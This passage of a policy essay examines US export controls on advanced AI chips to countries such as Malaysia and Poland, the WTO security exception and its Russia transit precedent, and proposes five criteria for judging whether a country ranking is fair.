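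The January 2026 rule on China also weakens the security case. Kumar lists a 25 per cent tariff among its conditions, but a tariff does not make an H200 less useful to an army. BIS can fairly say that it offered China only older chips and attached other safeguards. But the November rule requires a licence for those same chips in Malaysia, so their age cannot explain why Malaysia needs new restrictions.

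A rule can be justified even if the motives behind it are mixed. A ban on diseased cattle, for example, may protect public health even if local farmers profit from it. But when motives are mixed, outsiders should check how well the rule fits the danger rather than simply accept the government's description of it.

### What the WTO's security exception allows

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the World Trade Organization's main treaty on goods, generally forbids members to restrict exports through quotas or licences. Any advantage a member gives to goods bound for one member must also be given to similar goods bound for all the others. A system that caps exports to Poland but not to Germany seems to break both rules, so the United States would need an exception.

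Article XXI provides one for security. A member may take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action falls into one of three groups:

- action relating to nuclear materials;
- action relating to trade in arms, or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment;
- action in time of war "or other emergency in international relations".

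The main legal dispute is over how much the words "which it considers" cover. The United States reads them as leaving the whole question to each government, which would require a panel hearing a complaint to stop as soon as a government invokes the exception.

In 2019, the WTO panel in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* rejected the view that panels cannot review a government's use of the security exception in Article XXI of the GATT. Russia had invoked the exception to defend its restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory by road and rail to reach Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The panel held that it could decide for itself whether an emergency existed. Governments could largely define their own essential security interests, but they had to do so in good faith and could not relabel an ordinary trade interest as security. The measure also had to be at least a plausible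 way to protect those interests. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine was clearly an emergency and the restrictions were plausibly connected to it.

The panel added that a government must explain its security interest more precisely when the situation is further from armed conflict. The United States could plausibly argue that China's military would use diverted chips and that a licence requirement for Malaysia helps prevent diversion. It would have more trouble justifying a cap on Latvia. And if it favoured American cloud companies only because they were American, the exception should not cover that part of a rule.

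A ranked state would still gain little by suing. In December 2022 WTO panels ruled against the United States over its steel and aluminium tariffs and its labelling rule for goods from Hong Kong, finding no emergency serious enough to justify either. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members because Washington had blocked new appointments, so the rulings never took legal effect.

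Even a final victory would mainly have let the winner retaliate by raising its own trade barriers. Malaysia could tax American machinery, but its own factories would pay more for it. GATT covers goods, so it would also be an uncertain basis for a complaint about access to a model over the internet.

Other courts offer little more. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented, and the United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts BIS from most of the ordinary rules under which American courts review government agencies. When Singapore appeared on the November list, it had no better way to defend its reputation than a press statement, which Ang quotes as calling the country "a trusted international business hub".

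### A test for a conditional regime

Courts are thus unlikely to settle whether a ranking is fair, but outsiders can still use these five questions to judge whether it is defensible. The earlier eight questions compared the chip rules with the old doctrine to show how alike the two regimes are.

1. Has the ranking state published a reason for each country's place, and does the reason name a specific risk? "Chips are going missing from your ports" is a reason that a government can investigate or dispute. A weak "ecosystem" is not.
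2. Does the ranking state accept the same conditions for itself and its own companies? A government is less likely to impose a pointless or oppressive condition if its own voters have to meet it.
3. Can a country move up by doing something within its power? It can inspect warehouses and prosecute smugglers, but it cannot make itself a founding member of an intelligence alliance.
4. Does someone other than the ranking state review the decision? The reviewer need not be a court. A panel of technical experts from several countries could check an estimate of missing chips.
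5. Does the ranking end on a fixed date unless the ranking state justifies it again? Without an end date, a country has to prove that it no longer deserves a restriction, even after the original danger has passed.

A regime can be defensible without meeting all five conditions. In an emergency, a government may have to act before anyone can review the evidence, and it may have to keep some intelligence secret. But each exception should make the other conditions stricter. A secret reason is easier to accept if the restriction lasts only six months and applies to American companies too.

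| Condition | January 2025 framework | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reason tied to a specific risk | Partly; general risks, but no findings for each country | Mostly; the risk of diversion through five named countries |
| Same conditions for the ranking state | Partly; American companies faced limits abroad but not at home | No; American-owned companies need no licence in the five countries |
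| Reachable route upward | Yes for companies; countries could at most double their cap | Licences for companies; no stated route for countries |
| Review by someone else | No | No |
| End date | Caps set only through 2027; licence requirement had none | None stated |

The framework did fairly well for companies. A Malaysian company could look up what it had to do to get more chips, and Harithas counts 19 requirements for a company that wanted approval to build worldwide. Many of the security conditions also applied to American companies that built abroad. The framework did much worse for countries such as Poland, which had no stated shortcoming to correct.

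The November rule has a better reason for its list and affects far fewer countries. But BIS describes the five listed countries as having both a "higher-than-normal" and an "unacceptable" risk of diversion, and a risk can be higher than normal yet still acceptable with monthly inspections. According to the rule's summary, the Secretary of Commerce may add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, and countries that tolerate evasion risk a lower status under American export controls. The summary does not explain how a country would get off the list.

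BIS could fix much of this without giving up the controls. It could publish its estimate of how many chips have gone missing from each listed country, and promise to remove a country from the list once location checks had accounted for nearly all its chips for a year. The restrictions could lapse after two years unless BIS produced new evidence. BIS could also extend the American companies' exemption to non-American companies that accepted the same reporting and audits. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider raising their concerns during the comment period, when foreign governments could also propose these changes.

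Burga's plan would meet more of the test's conditions than either rule, because it ties access to a risk that officials can measure and would revise the list as they learned more. However, gaining more access under the plan depends partly on American chip designers. A Malaysian company could not get its full allowance of certified chips until someone made them. Burga opposes requiring every exported chip to have all the new features at once, since some of the features still need years of research. Location checks are ready much sooner, and the United States could make them fairer by requiring them in its own large data centres.

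### Whether principled criteria are still a ranking by the strong

Kumar wants similar reforms, including public criteria and some form of review, and he would also let the affected states help set the criteria. But he raises the serious objection that even these criteria would create another system for sorting countries, and that states with more advanced technology would have more influence over what counted as principled.

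He is right, and the five questions have the same problem. American companies design most of the chips, so American engineers would have a large say in what counts as a reliable location check. His view also fits the history of the League of Nations, whose written criteria for ending a mandate did not stop Britain from getting the result it wanted in Iraq.

Kumar nonetheless concludes that shared governance would be better than none. He cites the International Atomic Energy Agency as evidence that international oversight of a dangerous technology is possible, although the agency has its own hierarchy. He also admits that powerful states have almost no desire to put their advantages under outside control. An international chip agency is therefore unlikely soon.

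Letting every affected state help set the criteria could also make the controls fail. Russia has already blocked new chip controls in the Wassenaar Arrangement, and a body that gave China a veto would be unlikely to restrict sales to China. Countries that receive chips but are not the target of the controls, such as Malaysia and Poland, could help set the criteria without creating this problem.

Sorting countries by whether they meet a standard is not wrong in itself. Countries license doctors and pilots, and most people object only if the examiner is biased or keeps the pass mark secret. Criteria limit a powerful state most when they can work against its own interests. That could happen if the United States applied a condition to its own companies or accepted an outside reviewer's decision, but it has offered to do neither.

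A smaller change would still help countries such as Malaysia, whose government did not know in November 2026 who was importing advanced chips. If location checks became common and the United States shared the results, both governments could work from the same count of missing chips. The United States would still set the criteria for access, but Malaysia could prove that it met them.
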